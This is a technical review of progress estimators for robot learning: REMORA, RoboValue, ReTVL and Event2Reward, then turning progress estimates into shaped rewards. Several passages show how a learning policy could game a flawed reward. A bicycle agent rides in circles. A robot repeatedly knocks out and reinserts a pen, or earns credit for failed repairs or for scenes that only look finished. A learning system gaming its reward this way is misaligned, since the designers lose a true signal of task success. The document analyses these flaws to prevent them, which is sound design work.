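Sometimes the history is incomplete and a frame could belong to either of two stages. Suppose the evidence fits 20% and 80% progress equally well. The average, 50%, is wrong by 30 points in both cases. Training often encourages this estimate anyway, because many models learn to minimise squared error. An estimate of 50% has an expected squared error of 900, compared with 1,800 for an estimate of 20% or 80%, which would be wrong by 60 points half the time.

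REMORA, which Wang and colleagues trained on their parcel and medicine-bottle recordings, avoids averaging by predicting a probability for each of 201 progress values, spaced half a point apart. It then looks for peaks in this distribution and picks the one closest to its previous estimate:

ŷ_t = the peak z that minimises |z − ŷ_(t−1)|.

Here is an invented example in which the previous estimate was 19% and the robot really is in the earlier stage:

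| Moment | Predicted peaks | Average (%) | Median (%) | Closest peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% (probability 0.60), 80% (0.40) | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 21% (0.45), 81% (0.55) | 54 | 81 | 21 |
| 3 | 22% (0.60), 82% (0.40) | 46 | 22 | 22 |

The average is never close to either stage. The median is right twice but jumps by 60 points when the probabilities shift slightly. Choosing the closest peak keeps the estimate in the same stage, though it could also keep it in the wrong stage for as long as the distribution still had a peak there. This estimate can fall as well as rise, which matters because REMORA's training labels include drops in progress when the robot makes a mistake.

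This rule cannot count scoops by itself. After the first scoop, the estimate is 33%. When the robot returns to the jar, picture A fits 17%, 50% and 83%, and both 17% and 50% are equally close to 33%. Choosing 50% requires other evidence that one scoop is already in the mug.

REMORA's visual memory is meant to provide such information. For each camera, the model keeps eight sets of numbers that summarise what it has seen. When a new frame arrives, it forms a candidate memory C from the old memory M and the frame, and blends the two:

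M_new = (1 − g)M_old + gC,

followed by a rescaling step. The model chooses g, between 0 and 1, separately for each number. A low g preserves the past. At a constant g of 0.1, only about 4% of the original content would remain after 30 updates, so remembering an early event throughout a long task requires values very close to 0. Training does not teach this directly, because the error at one frame does not pass back to earlier memory updates.

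Wang and colleagues compared the estimates with progress labels based on hand-marked stages and mistakes. They used 196 test recordings of parcels and 120 of medicine bottles. SARM, the comparison model, was trained on the same labels.

| Method | Parcels, error (points) | Parcels, rank correlation | Bottles, error (points) | Bottles, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 | 3.31 | 0.959 |
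| REMORA with the median instead of the closest peak | 1.09 | 0.999 | 6.04 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 3.47 | 0.978 |

Choosing the closest peak cut the error by 45% for bottles but made almost no difference for parcels. The bottle test set has 25 recordings that contain mistakes, while the parcel test set has one. On the bottle task, REMORA's advantage over SARM is small, and SARM orders the frames better. But REMORA's curves are much smoother on both tasks, which would matter if changes in the estimate were used as a reward.

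The evidence for the visual memory is weaker. On the parcel task, Wang and colleagues replaced it with four frames from the recent past. The error was 1.49 points when the frames covered a tenth of a second, 1.20 for one second and 1.14 for three seconds, compared with 1.10 with the memory. More history helps, but three seconds provided nearly all of the benefit. Neither task requires the robot to repeat an identical action a set number of times, so REMORA's ability to count is untested.

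## Mistakes, recoveries and tasks that do not advance steadily

A progress estimate that only rises is wrong whenever a robot undoes its own work. An estimate based on how the scene looks fails when the robot has to take things apart before it can finish the task. Distinguishing lost progress from necessary disassembly takes knowledge of what the task requires and a record of what has happened.

### What a correct curve looks like

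Suppose a robot has to reorganise a drawer in which three tools lie in the wrong compartments. It takes out all three and then puts each one where it belongs, so there are six moves worth about 17 points each. Along the way it knocks a tool back out and has to replace it:

| Moment | Tools in the drawer | Correct progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 |
| One tool out | 2 | 17 |
| Two tools out | 1 | 33 |
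| All tools out | 0 | 50 |
| One tool back | 1 | 67 |
| Two tools back | 2 | 83 |
| Robot knocks one out | 1 | 67 |
| Two tools back again | 2 | 83 |
| All tools back | 3 | 100 |

Emptying the drawer is a necessary step, so progress should rise even though the drawer looks less and less like the finished one. Knocking a tool out is a setback, so progress should fall by the amount the lost move had added, then return once the robot has repaired the damage. An estimator that judged progress by counting the tools in the drawer would mark the robot down for emptying it, and its estimates would have a rank correlation with time of only 0.09.

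The tools can go back in any order, and returning each one should add 17 points whether it goes back first or last. If the steps differed in size, the order would change the shape of the curve but not the credit for each step.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives annotators rules for identifying setbacks, stalls and recoveries. Under these rules, a missed grasp does not lose progress unless the robot was already holding the object, and waiting is not automatically a stall if the task requires it. Moving again after a mistake does not count as a recovery until the robot has restored what it lost.

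VOC handles detours correctly, since progress and time rise together, but it penalises an estimator for lowering its progress estimate during a setback. The correct curve in the table has a VOC of only 0.96. Wang and colleagues therefore measure rank correlation against labels that fall during mistakes instead of against time.

### Agreement with human rankings

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. The reward models were GVL with GPT-5, the 8B version of Robo-Dopamine, and ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. For each pair of attempts at a task, they checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same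 order as the human evaluator, which guessing would do half the time.

Agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 across the three models for picking and placing objects. It fell to the low or middle 0.60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools. In one attempt at pouring nuts from a cup onto a plate, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while nuts spilled off the plate, even though the GVL prompt had explicitly told GPT-5 to take undesired and unsafe behaviour into account.

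Some of these errors involve more than progress. In another recording, a robot lifted a lid and put it on the table as instructed, but knocked the lid into a bowl it was supposed to avoid. All three models gave high scores. The collision broke a condition of the task without undoing any of the lifting, and it is not obvious how a single percentage should reflect that. The spilled nuts are a clearer failure of progress estimation, because the nuts ended up on the table instead of the plate.

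The way the study ranks attempts could also cause disagreement. Tian and colleagues add up the scores of all the frames in an attempt, so a long attempt can outrank a better short one. A success that rises evenly from 0 to 100 over 20 frames totals 1,000, while a failure that stays around 40 for 60 frames totals about 2,400. Using the same number of frames for every attempt would not fully solve this. Over 30 frames, a success that rises evenly totals 1,500, but an attempt that reaches 60 by the second frame and then stalls totals 1,740. Comparing the final scores as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the estimates themselves.

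Tian and colleagues then tried to improve GVL by adding examples of failure to the prompt, in three versions:

- **Descriptions:** a language model summarised the evaluators' written comments into common failures for each task, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it. This gave little or no improvement.
- **Descriptions and video frames:** adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, where mistakes are easy to see.
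- **Descriptions, frames and scores:** adding a score for every frame of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

Nobody had scored the failed attempts frame by frame, so the researchers had GPT-5 do it. They asked it to score a pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. In a recording where the robot dropped a wiper, the estimate fell sharply at the drop only when the prompt included this example.

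The gains are encouraging, but the hints came from human feedback on the same tasks, and a new task would have no such feedback. The hardest categories are also small, with 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks.

### Noticing a mistake and its repair

RoboValue tests mistakes more directly, with groups of recordings that start with the same mistake and then diverge. In one group, a robot sets a teapot down partly off its mat. Depending on the recording, it then leaves the teapot there, moves it fully onto the mat, or tries to move it but leaves it still partly off.

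One test measures how accurately a model locates the start of a mistake. Liu and colleagues find the largest fall in the model's progress estimate, ignoring small reversals, and take the peak just before it as the predicted onset. The error is the distance between the predicted and annotated onsets, as a share of the recording's length. If the estimate never falls, the model gets the largest error possible for that recording.

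The recovery test checks whether the estimate moves in the right direction at each stage. To pass, it must fall during the initial mistake and then behave as follows:

- **No repair:** it must not rise overall while the error continues.
- **Successful repair:** it must rise during the attempt and keep rising once the result is visible.
- **Failed repair:** it must rise during the attempt, then fall once the failure is visible.

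A recording passes only if every stage is right. For evenly spaced estimates, the direction of a stage is the sign of

D = Σ(v_j − v_i) / Σ|v_j − v_i|,

where the sums run over every pair with i earlier than j. If the estimates after a failed repair are 60, 50, 65 and 70, then D = 45/65 ≈ 0.69. The estimate fell at first, but the stage counts as a rise, so the recording fails.

The table gives the results for both tests, along with a score for alternative orders. The last three rows are references.

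| Estimator | Error in locating the mistake (% of recording) | Recovery score (%) | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7 | 32.5 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34.8 | 28.2 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.9 | 23.3 | 0.33 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 37.0 | 16.0 | 0.38 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1 | 18.7 | 0.21 |
| Flora | 25.5 | 26.5 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC | 35.7 | 33.8 | 0.00 |
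| Random numbers | 32.2 | 16.8 | −0.70 |
| Time counter | 72.4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Curve drawn from the annotations | 0.4 | 100 | 0.86 |

Gemini, Claude and both versions of TOPReward locate the mistake less accurately than random numbers do, and GPT-6.1 Sol is only slightly more accurate than random. In a one-minute recording, GPT-6.1 Sol's average error would be about 18 seconds, which is too imprecise to penalise the movement that caused the problem. A model whose progress estimate falls at the mistake can still do badly on this measure if the estimate falls further at some other moment.

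The recovery scores are also low, although random numbers would pass only about one recording in six. Their chance of passing is 1/4 when there are two stages to get right and 1/8 when there are three, and the average of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 is 1/6. GPT-6.1 Sol passes about twice as often as random numbers would. RoboFAC, a 7B model fine-tuned to answer questions about robot failures, has the best score among the models that saw no demonstration of the task. But its VOC on ordinary demonstrations is only 0.20, and its estimate rises after only 53% of successful repairs. Some of its success at noticing failures probably comes from estimates that fall too readily.

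The results for failed repairs show where the estimates go wrong:

| Estimator | Falls at the mistake (%) | Rises during the repair attempt (%) | Falls after the attempt fails (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.5 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.3 | 64.3 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.9 | 57.1 | 45.6 | 14.3 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.6 | 73.3 | 28.3 | 12.8 |
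| Flora | 61.5 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| RoboFAC | 72.4 | 53.8 | 64.6 | 36.2 |

The common error is to raise the estimate during the repair attempt and then not lower it when the attempt fails. GPT-6.1 Sol lowers it about half the time, which is roughly chance level. TOPReward with the 32B model lowers it in just over a quarter of cases, which is consistent with its score's tendency to rise with elapsed time. If such estimates were used as a reward, a robot would be rewarded for attempting a repair even when the repair failed, and a policy could learn to exploit this.

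GPT-6.1 Sol does poorly here, although its order on reversed videos is nearly perfect. The size of the change may explain the difference, since a reversed video eventually undoes the whole task, while a teapot slightly off its mat barely changes the picture.

It is debatable whether the recovery test should require estimated progress to rise during an attempt that will eventually fail. The requirement makes sense for a value function, since a robot that has regrasped a dropped object is more likely to succeed than one that has not. But an estimator that raised its estimate only after the repair had worked would fail the test, even though its reward might be safer.

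### Steps in a different order

To test alternative orders, Liu and colleagues measure how much the estimate rises over the same step in different valid solutions. With G for the typical size of these gains and D for their typical variation between solutions (both root mean squares),

order consistency = (G − D)/(G + D).

Suppose placing a cup adds 30 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes last, and the same is true of placing a canister. The median gain for each is 20 and every gain differs from it by 10, so the score is (20 − 10)/(20 + 10) ≈ 0.33. If the gains were identical, the score would be 1.

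This kind of dependence on position appears in a task where the robot lays out a tea set. The 8B preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave the cup much more credit when the robot placed it last instead of first, and gave the canister less credit when the robot placed it first instead of last. The model's consistency on the task was −0.41, and Robometer's was 0.02. Both models were more consistent when the robot put objects into a pen holder in a different order. This is an easier test because every step is much the same action, so a model can give later insertions more credit than earlier ones and still look consistent.

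GPT-6.1 Sol is the most consistent model, at 0.67, but a time counter scores 0.75. The counter's estimate rises by the same amount for a step wherever it occurs, as long as the step takes up the same share of the recording. High consistency is therefore useful only in an estimator that also responds to the task.

Different orders of the same steps should not always receive exactly equal values. If placing the canister first leaves less room for the cup, the order changes how much work remains, and a value function should reflect that. RoboValue has no separate test for detours, so it is unclear how well these models would handle the emptied drawer.

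### Reversed clips as artificial setbacks

Most robot datasets contain few mistakes, so models trained on them get few examples of falling progress. Reversing part of a successful demonstration creates such examples without any annotation. For example, a ten-frame demonstration can be played up to frame 6 and then backwards to frame 3. If each frame keeps its original label, the labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3. ReWiND and Robometer both use reversed segments in training.

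The method assumes that losing progress looks like making progress in reverse, but the two often look different. A reversed video of a pour shows nuts flying off the plate and back into the cup. A reversed video of a grasp shows the gripper gently lowering a bottle and letting go, whereas a real drop is quick and may leave the bottle on its side. Nie and colleagues point out that rearranging the frames of a successful demonstration cannot show a failure state that was never in it.

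Reversing a video that contains a detour can also produce conflicting examples. In the drawer task, the reversed removal of a tool shows it going into the drawer as the progress label falls. Later in the same demonstration, a tool goes into the drawer as the label rises. The model has to distinguish which compartment the tool is in to reconcile the two.

Training on reversed clips seems to help with reversed videos more than with real mistakes. Robometer does well on RoboValue's reversed videos, but its recovery score is only 24.8%. Qin and colleagues tested Robometer on real recordings with second attempts and compared its estimates before a mistake with those around the start of the correction. The earlier estimate was higher, as it should be, in only 8.6% of comparisons.

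### Labelling retries

Qin and colleagues' own method, ReTVL, uses real mistakes and asks annotators for very little. They mark the moment at which the robot begins to correct itself, and do not have to decide when the mistake started or when the recovery ended. Training then assumes that the value is lowest around that moment. For each pair of moments near the mark, with V₊ for the estimate that should be higher and V₋ for the one that should be lower, the loss is

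−w log σ((V₊ − V₋)/τ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The weight w shrinks as the higher-value moment gets further from the mark, because the boundaries of a mistake are uncertain. Frames away from any retry keep the ordinary label t/T, which holds the overall scale in place.

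The researchers trained on 30 recordings for each of four real tasks and tested on 20 others per task:

| Method | VOC | Value before the mistake above value at the retry | Value after the recovery above value at the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| Value model in the style of π∗0.6 | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

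Any curve that rises with time does well in the last column, so the column before it is the real test. The three other methods do worse than random guessing there. Training on pairwise comparisons also seems to matter. When Qin and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce a progress curve with drops added by hand, it got the value before the mistake right in only 48.6% of comparisons.

They then used the estimates to give harmful movements less weight when training a policy to copy imperfect demonstrations. The average success rate over the four tasks was 80%, compared with 63% using the π∗0.6-style value model and 41% when all movements had equal weight.

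ReTVL's assumption does not hold when a correction fails. The training pairs still require the value to rise after the robot starts correcting itself, which could teach the model the same error that RoboValue often finds. A second attempt would add a new mark and another drop in value, but if the robot gave up, there would be neither. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that unsuccessful corrections and exploratory retries may not fit the pattern.

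### Labelling the whole error

Wang and colleagues mark the beginning and end of each mistake in ReSTEP, the 3,156 recordings of parcels and medicine bottles on which they trained REMORA. Each stage of the task covers a fixed range of progress, and the label normally rises in a straight line from one end of the range to the other. During a mistake, it falls. If the mistake lasts L frames, the label before it is v and the slope before it is α, then the label drops in each frame by

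β = min(α, v/L).

The label therefore falls no faster than it was rising, and never goes below 0. After the mistake ends at frame c, the label rises again with the slope

α⁺ = (B − (v − βL))/(d − c),

which brings it to the stage's final value B at the stage's last frame d.

Suppose grasping a bottle covers progress from 0 to 0.30 and takes 100 frames, so α = 0.003. The gripper loses the bottle at frame 50, where the label is 0.15. The mistake lasts 20 frames, and the label falls by 0.003 per frame to 0.09. The robot then has 30 frames left in the stage, so the label must rise by 0.21/30 = 0.007 per frame, more than twice as fast as before the mistake.

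The label's direction is more reliable than its size, because the formula assumes that longer mistakes do more damage. It can therefore penalize a slow fumble more than a drop that takes a third of a second, even if the drop sends the robot back to the start of the grasp.

REMORA and SARM were both trained on the falling labels, so REMORA's small advantage in accuracy on the bottle recordings does not show how much those labels help. Every ReSTEP recording ends in success, so none includes a mistake that the robot never repairs.

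### Comparing moments within a run

Event2Reward avoids having to decide how much progress a mistake costs. If a cup slips from the gripper onto the table, it is hard to say what percentage remains, but there is clearly less than just before the slip. Annotators mark such events and the moments to compare, and training turns them into constraints:

- During a stall, the estimate should stay close to its earlier value.
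- During a setback that the robot repairs, it should be lower than both before and after.
- If the robot makes no further progress, the estimate should not rise above its last justified value.
- If the robot never repairs a setback, the estimate should stay below its earlier value.

For a repaired setback, with p_a for the estimate before it, p_r for the estimate after the repair and p_t for an estimate in between, the loss is

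max(0, p_t − min(p_a, p_r) + m)².

The margin m is part of the training rule and does not measure the damage. If p_a = 0.60, p_r = 0.58 and m = 0.05, the loss is zero when p_t is at most 0.53. An estimate of 0.65 gives a loss of (0.65 − 0.53)² = 0.0144. Successful runs without such events keep their time-based labels.

The method depends on annotators recognising the events correctly. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and people label the recordings independently, then sent conflicts to another reviewer. The model and the human annotators chose the same main category for 87.6% of the 8,146 recordings kept from RoboArena. The full collection of 72,592 recordings consists mostly of failures, unlike ReSTEP. Because annotators judge each event against the whole instruction, they can avoid marking a necessary detour as a loss, which automatic reversal cannot do.

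To measure how the labels affect the estimates, the researchers continued training the same model with different labels and tested each version on 46 simulated runs with a setback that the robot never repaired. The model satisfied 41.6% of the comparisons when trained with time labels alone and 54.5% when the event comparisons were added, so it still got nearly half of them wrong.

Training on the event comparisons alone did slightly better, at 58.9%, but the estimates then varied by only 0.002 over an average run. They often moved in the right direction, but by too little to be useful as a reward without rescaling. Training on both kinds of label gave an average range of 0.51.

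## Turning progress estimates into a shaped reward

A progress estimator gives one number per frame, but a learning robot needs a reward for each step it takes. The simplest options are to reward the robot for the progress level it has reached or for the change in progress since the previous step. These two rewards can favor opposite behavior even when the estimates are perfect.

### Level or change

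Suppose a policy folds the dress at a steady rate and finishes at step 30, which ends the episode. Its progress after step t is t/30, so if the reward is the level, it collects

(1 + 2 + … + 30)/30 = 15.5.

A second policy works at the same speed but stops at 90% after step 27, leaving the last sleeve unfolded, and stays still until the time limit at step 100. It collects 12.6 on the way up and 0.9 for each of the remaining 73 steps. The total is 78.3, about five times the reward for finishing.

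This happens because the episode ends at success, so the policy stops collecting reward. If every episode runs to step 100, the first policy collects another 70 for keeping the dress folded, and its total of 85.5 beats the second policy's 78.3. Whether rewarding the level of progress works therefore depends on when the episode ends, however good the estimates are.

If the reward is the change in estimated progress, the totals are 1.0 and 0.9, and waiting adds no reward. Losses must count as well as gains. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early experiment in which researchers rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for gains could keep collecting reward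 by repeatedly putting a pen in the holder and knocking it out.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. They start from a potential Φ, which can be any score of the state. Estimated progress is a natural choice. For a step from state s to state s′, the bonus is

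F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The robot receives the task reward plus F. With γ = 1, F is simply the change in progress.

To see what the robot can earn from these bonuses, add them up over T steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

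γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

A robot gains no shaping reward by moving in a circle, because the total shaping reward depends only on the first and last states. If the term for the final state vanishes, shaping lowers the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies under the task reward doesn't change.

The same argument works for single actions. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the robot can expect after taking it. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that this holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus that depends only on the transition can change the best policy in some environment.

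If shaping doesn't change the best policy, it can only help by speeding up learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values include the potential. Progress estimates used as the potential therefore act like a first guess about which states are valuable. The learner needs less practice when this guess is good and extra practice to correct it when it is bad.

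### Shaping without a task reward

Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy for the reward it is added to. If there is no task reward, all policies are equally good, and they remain so after shaping. Over an infinite discounted horizon, γ^T shrinks to zero and the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does, so the robot receives the same total for folding the dress as for throwing it on the floor.

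Over a short horizon, the final term, γ^T times the last progress estimate, is still significant, so the robot earns the most reward by ending in whatever state looks most finished. With 30 steps and γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.74. A folded dress is worth 0.74 and a dress that looks 90% folded is worth 0.67, but a dress with its loose sleeve tucked out of the camera's view may also be worth 0.74.

A good example is *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026), a system for learning several robot tasks one after another. Its progress estimates come from a network trained on unlabelled expert videos, not from a prompted VLM. The network predicts progress from the first image, the current image and an image of the goal, and this prediction serves as the potential Φ. The reward is γΦ(o_t) − Φ(o_(t−1)), with images o in place of states. Tan and colleagues state that this guarantees policy invariance, citing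 Ng and colleagues. In the published training procedure, however, the robot collects its attempts with this reward alone, so there is no task reward whose best policy the theorem could preserve.

ProgAgent still learns three simulated tasks, with success rates of 98.8% for pressing a button, 73.5% for opening a door and 72.6% for closing a window. Rank2Reward, another method that learns a reward from video, reached 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7%. ProgAgent also has components that protect earlier skills, so the contribution of the reward is hard to isolate. But the results suggest that changes in progress can train a policy over episodes of limited length, where the final term counts.

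That would also explain why ProgAgent needs protection against scenes that only look finished. During training, it pushes the predictions for the robot's own attempts towards zero with high uncertainty, while the expert videos keep the predictions for good behaviour from changing. Removing this correction substantially lowered the success rate on the window task, which the paper attributes to false high scores in unfamiliar states.

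### Matching the discount

It is tempting to drop γ from the formula and pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the learning algorithm discounts future rewards, the middle terms no longer cancel. The discounted total becomes

γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) Φ(s_(T−1))].

The part in square brackets rewards the level of progress itself, at 1% strength if γ = 0.99. A robot can now gain reward by making progress and then undoing it. If it gains 17 points by inserting a pen and knocks the pen out 20 steps later, the discounted loss is only 13.9 points, for a net gain of 3.1. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this kind of distortion a semantic trap, in which the robot pursues high intermediate rewards instead of the task. They avoid it by keeping γ in the formula.

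Keeping γ has a side effect. When progress stands still, F is −(1 − γ)Φ, a small penalty. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, note that this mildly discourages actions that achieve nothing, which sounds helpful. But on a long task it can also swamp real progress. In a perfect demonstration of 1,000 steps, each step adds 0.001 to the potential, so with γ = 0.99,

F = 0.99(Φ + 0.001) − Φ ≈ 0.001 − 0.01Φ.

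This bonus turns negative once the dress is about 10% folded, so every step in the remaining 90% of a perfect demonstration brings a small penalty. The best policy does not change, but a learner that has not yet found the reward at the end gets little signal to keep folding. With a discount factor above about 0.999, the bonus stays positive throughout.

### The end of an episode

For the final term to vanish in a finite episode, every terminal state must have zero potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) follows this rule, as does Event2Reward by Nie and colleagues. The last shaping bonus therefore subtracts all the robot's accumulated progress at the moment it succeeds. If Φ is 0.97 just before the last step and γ = 1, that bonus is −0.97, and a success reward of 1 brings the step's total to 0.03.

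Then, in the two-policy example, the policy that finishes earns 1 in total, and the one that waits at 90% earns 0. Müller and Kudenko also cap the potential at 0.9 when the success reward is 1. This keeps the reward for the final step clearly positive, which encourages a robot still learning the task to take that step.

The potential must drop to zero when time runs out, as it does on success. If it kept its value at the time limit, a robot that waited at 90% would earn 0.9 for certain. If the robot instead attempted the last fold, it would succeed 80% of the time and earn 1, and otherwise end with a crumpled dress at 40% and earn 0.4. The attempt would earn 0.88 on average, so the robot would do better by waiting, even though it would never complete the task. With a potential of zero in both cases, the attempt earns 0.8 on average and waiting earns 0.

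### Potentials that change

A designer may want to improve the estimator while the robot is learning. Later work by Devlin and Kudenko, from 2012, extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time:

F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t).

The sum still telescopes because the number added when the robot enters a state is the same number subtracted when it leaves. Müller and Kudenko also recalculate the shaping rewards of all stored steps each time they retrain their potential, so that old and new experience use the same version of it.

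### Do VLM estimates qualify?

GVL scores do not fit the definition of a potential, which depends only on the state. They also depend on the other frames in the batch, so a half-folded dress can score higher in a failed attempt than in a successful one. A learner that updates on single steps would then get more reward for the first fold in the attempts that later failed. The total reward over each attempt would still be right, because GVL gives every frame one score and the first frame always gets 0. But the credit for individual steps would be distorted, and providing that credit is the reason to use a dense reward.

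Estimates that use the history can qualify if the potential is also defined over everything that has happened so far, because the terms then cancel as before. Zhao and colleagues define their potential this way for language-model agents in text-based household and science tasks. The learner also has to see the relevant history. If its value network gets only the current image, it cannot determine whether a repeated state has a potential of 33% or 67%, and the shaping reward will look random. In one experiment that Klassen presents, a program has to collect numbered flags in order, and the designers add the flags collected so far to the state. For a robot, a written list of completed steps could serve the same purpose.

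A VLM may also give different answers to the same question. This does little harm if the program queries the VLM once per frame, stores the answer and uses it for both the step into that frame and the step out of it. An estimate that is 5 points too high then raises the reward by 5 points on one step and lowers it by 5 on the next.

If the program instead requests two new estimates at every step, the errors no longer cancel. With 30 frames and independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points, the total over the attempt would be off by about 38 points, compared with 7 points when using stored answers. Models that directly output the change between two frames have a similar weakness. Their predicted changes may not add up to zero when the scene returns to its starting point, so a robot could gain reward by repeating a loop of actions.

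### How noise affects the sign

With stored answers, noise does not change what the robot should learn, but it can make learning very slow. In a steady demonstration with 30 frames, progress rises by 100/29 ≈ 3.4 points per frame. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two estimates has an error of

5 × √2 ≈ 7.1 points,

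about twice the true change. The chance that the estimated change has the wrong sign is the chance that a normal variable falls more than 3.4/7.1 ≈ 0.49 standard deviations below its mean, which is 31%. On nearly a third of the steps, a perfect demonstration would look as if it were losing progress. The learner would need to average about 17 visits to the same step before the true gain reached twice the standard error.

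Using the progress estimate itself as the reward is much less sensitive to estimation errors, because an error of 5 points hardly matters when the estimate is 60. This may partly explain why SOLE-R1 uses this reward, which Schroeder and colleagues found sufficient.

Comparing frames that are further apart helps, since the true change grows and the error does not:

| Frames between the two estimates | True gain (points) | Chance of the wrong sign | Time covered in a 200-second attempt |
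|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 31% | 7 seconds |
| 2 | 6.9 | 16% | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 10.3 | 7% | 21 seconds |
| 5 | 17.2 | 0.7% | 34 seconds |

A wider gap between frames makes credit assignment coarser. With a gap of five frames, a single reward covers a clumsy movement and everything else the robot did in half a minute.

Smoothing the estimates has nearly the same effect as comparing estimates m frames apart. When a moving average over the last m estimates advances by one frame, it changes by the difference between the newest estimate and the one m frames earlier, divided by m, so its sign is wrong exactly as often as with a gap of m frames. Smoothing also hides short setbacks. If the robot gains 3.4 points on each of four steps and then loses 17 at once, a five-frame average falls by less than 1 point.

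Averaging several estimates of the same frame avoids the blurring but multiplies the number of queries. Tan, Chen and colleagues combine three estimates: one building on the previous frame, one measured from the start, and one measured back from a picture of the goal. If the three errors were independent, this would reduce the share of wrong signs in the example from 31% to about 20%. As a check for unfamiliar scenes, their system gives the new values less weight when the start and goal estimates disagree, which keeps it closer to its previous progress value. A designer could do something similar with a prompted VLM by asking the question in two ways.

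Errors in real progress estimates are not independent, which can help or hurt. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a model that overrates one will often overrate the next, and subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the error they share. But if a model counts every repair attempt as progress, including the failed ones, averaging its estimates reduces random variation without correcting that mistake.

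Liang and colleagues measured how often estimators get the direction of progress right between moments one second apart in real robot videos. In "pair" queries, the model receives two frames. In "sequence" queries, it receives the whole sampled video in order. They counted an unchanged estimate as a miss.

| Estimator | Real rises scored as rises | Real falls scored as falls | Predicted falls that were real |
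|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 42% | 17% |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 60% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, pair | 90% | 33% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 85% | 24% | 70% |

GVL misses 27% of the real rises, so the invented error of 5 points is not too pessimistic. Only about one in six of the falls it predicts is real. Pair queries detect more of the falls, but most of the falls they report are not real. Sequence queries give few false alarms and often leave the estimate unchanged, which delays the credit for a good movement instead of penalizing it. That is probably less harmful for shaping, but a model that misses three quarters of all setbacks does little to discourage them.

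### Clipping

Designers often clip rewards to limit the effect of a wild estimate. Clipping the level to between 0 and 1 before calculating the change is harmless because the clipped level is still a potential, but clipping the change itself breaks the cancellation between gains and losses.

Setting all losses to zero lets a robot earn reward by repeatedly losing and regaining progress, as the circling bicycle did. A symmetrical limit on gains and losses can also reward this loop, because robots usually lose progress faster than they gain it. Suppose the limit is 5 points per step. A robot that drops a bottle loses 30 points of progress in one step but receives a penalty of only 5. It then regains the 30 points over six steps and receives reward for all of them, so the cycle earns it a net 25 points.

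### Giving up the guarantee on purpose

Zhao and colleagues deliberately use a version that does not telescope, to give each step a more informative reward. They keep γ in the bonus but discount the sum of future rewards more steeply, by γρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. If γ = 1 and the episode is long, the shaping part of the credit for a step is roughly

(weighted average of future potentials) − (current potential),

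where the potential k steps ahead has weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). At ρ = 0.9, the average looks about ten steps ahead. A step gets credit if the attempt is further along soon afterwards, and noise in single estimates largely averages out.

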